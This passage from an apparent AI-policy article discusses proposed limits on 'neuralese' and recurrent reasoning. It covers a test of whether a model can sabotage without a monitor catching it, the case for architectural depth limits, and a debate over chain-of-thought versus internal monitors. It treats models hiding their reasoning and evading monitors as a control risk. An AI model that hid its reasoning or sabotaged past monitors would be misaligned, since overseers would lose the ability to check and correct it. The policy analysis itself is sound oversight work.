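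Other proposals would restrict what companies may use. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* (neuralese is a common name for reasoning in unreadable vectors) suggests a limit based on results. A company could use a model internally only if the model failed to carry out sophisticated sabotage without being caught by a monitor, even after training or prompting designed to bring out its best attempt. The monitor could use any interpretability method the company uses in practice. A developer could therefore adopt recurrence as long as its monitoring kept up.

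One reply argues for a commitment on architecture as well. By the time a company can test a model for sabotage, it has spent heavily on training and has an incentive to interpret doubtful results generously. Changing the architecture would mean training again. The tests also cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that people have thought of. Finally, recurrence might do no visible harm at first but make unwritten reasoning improve faster with each generation, so clear evidence of harm would arrive only after the company depended on the design. The proposal's author answered that getting a technique removed is easier once there is clear evidence that it does harm.

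The case for an architectural limit is strongest against full recurrence. Developers can calculate depth before training, and the gap is several thousandfold, so there would be little dispute about whether a model exceeds the limit. Such a limit would do little about small numbers of loops, since 60 layers run twice are as deep as 120 distinct layers, which nobody proposes to ban. It would also miss improvements in unwritten reasoning that need no extra depth. Tests of what models can hide would cover both, so an architectural limit and these tests work better together.

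Some people at OpenAI doubt that readable reasoning is worth building rules around. Achiam called it too fragile to serve as a long-term safeguard and thought strategies relying on it would eventually fail. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that its fragility is no reason to break a useful tool before a replacement exists. In September 2026, an OpenAI employee who writes as roon predicted that a possible replacement, monitors that read a model's internals, would be at least as good within a year as monitors that read its chain of thought. Greenblatt didn't expect strong, working interpretability that soon, and thought internal monitors might become better only because written reasoning had lost nearly all its value.
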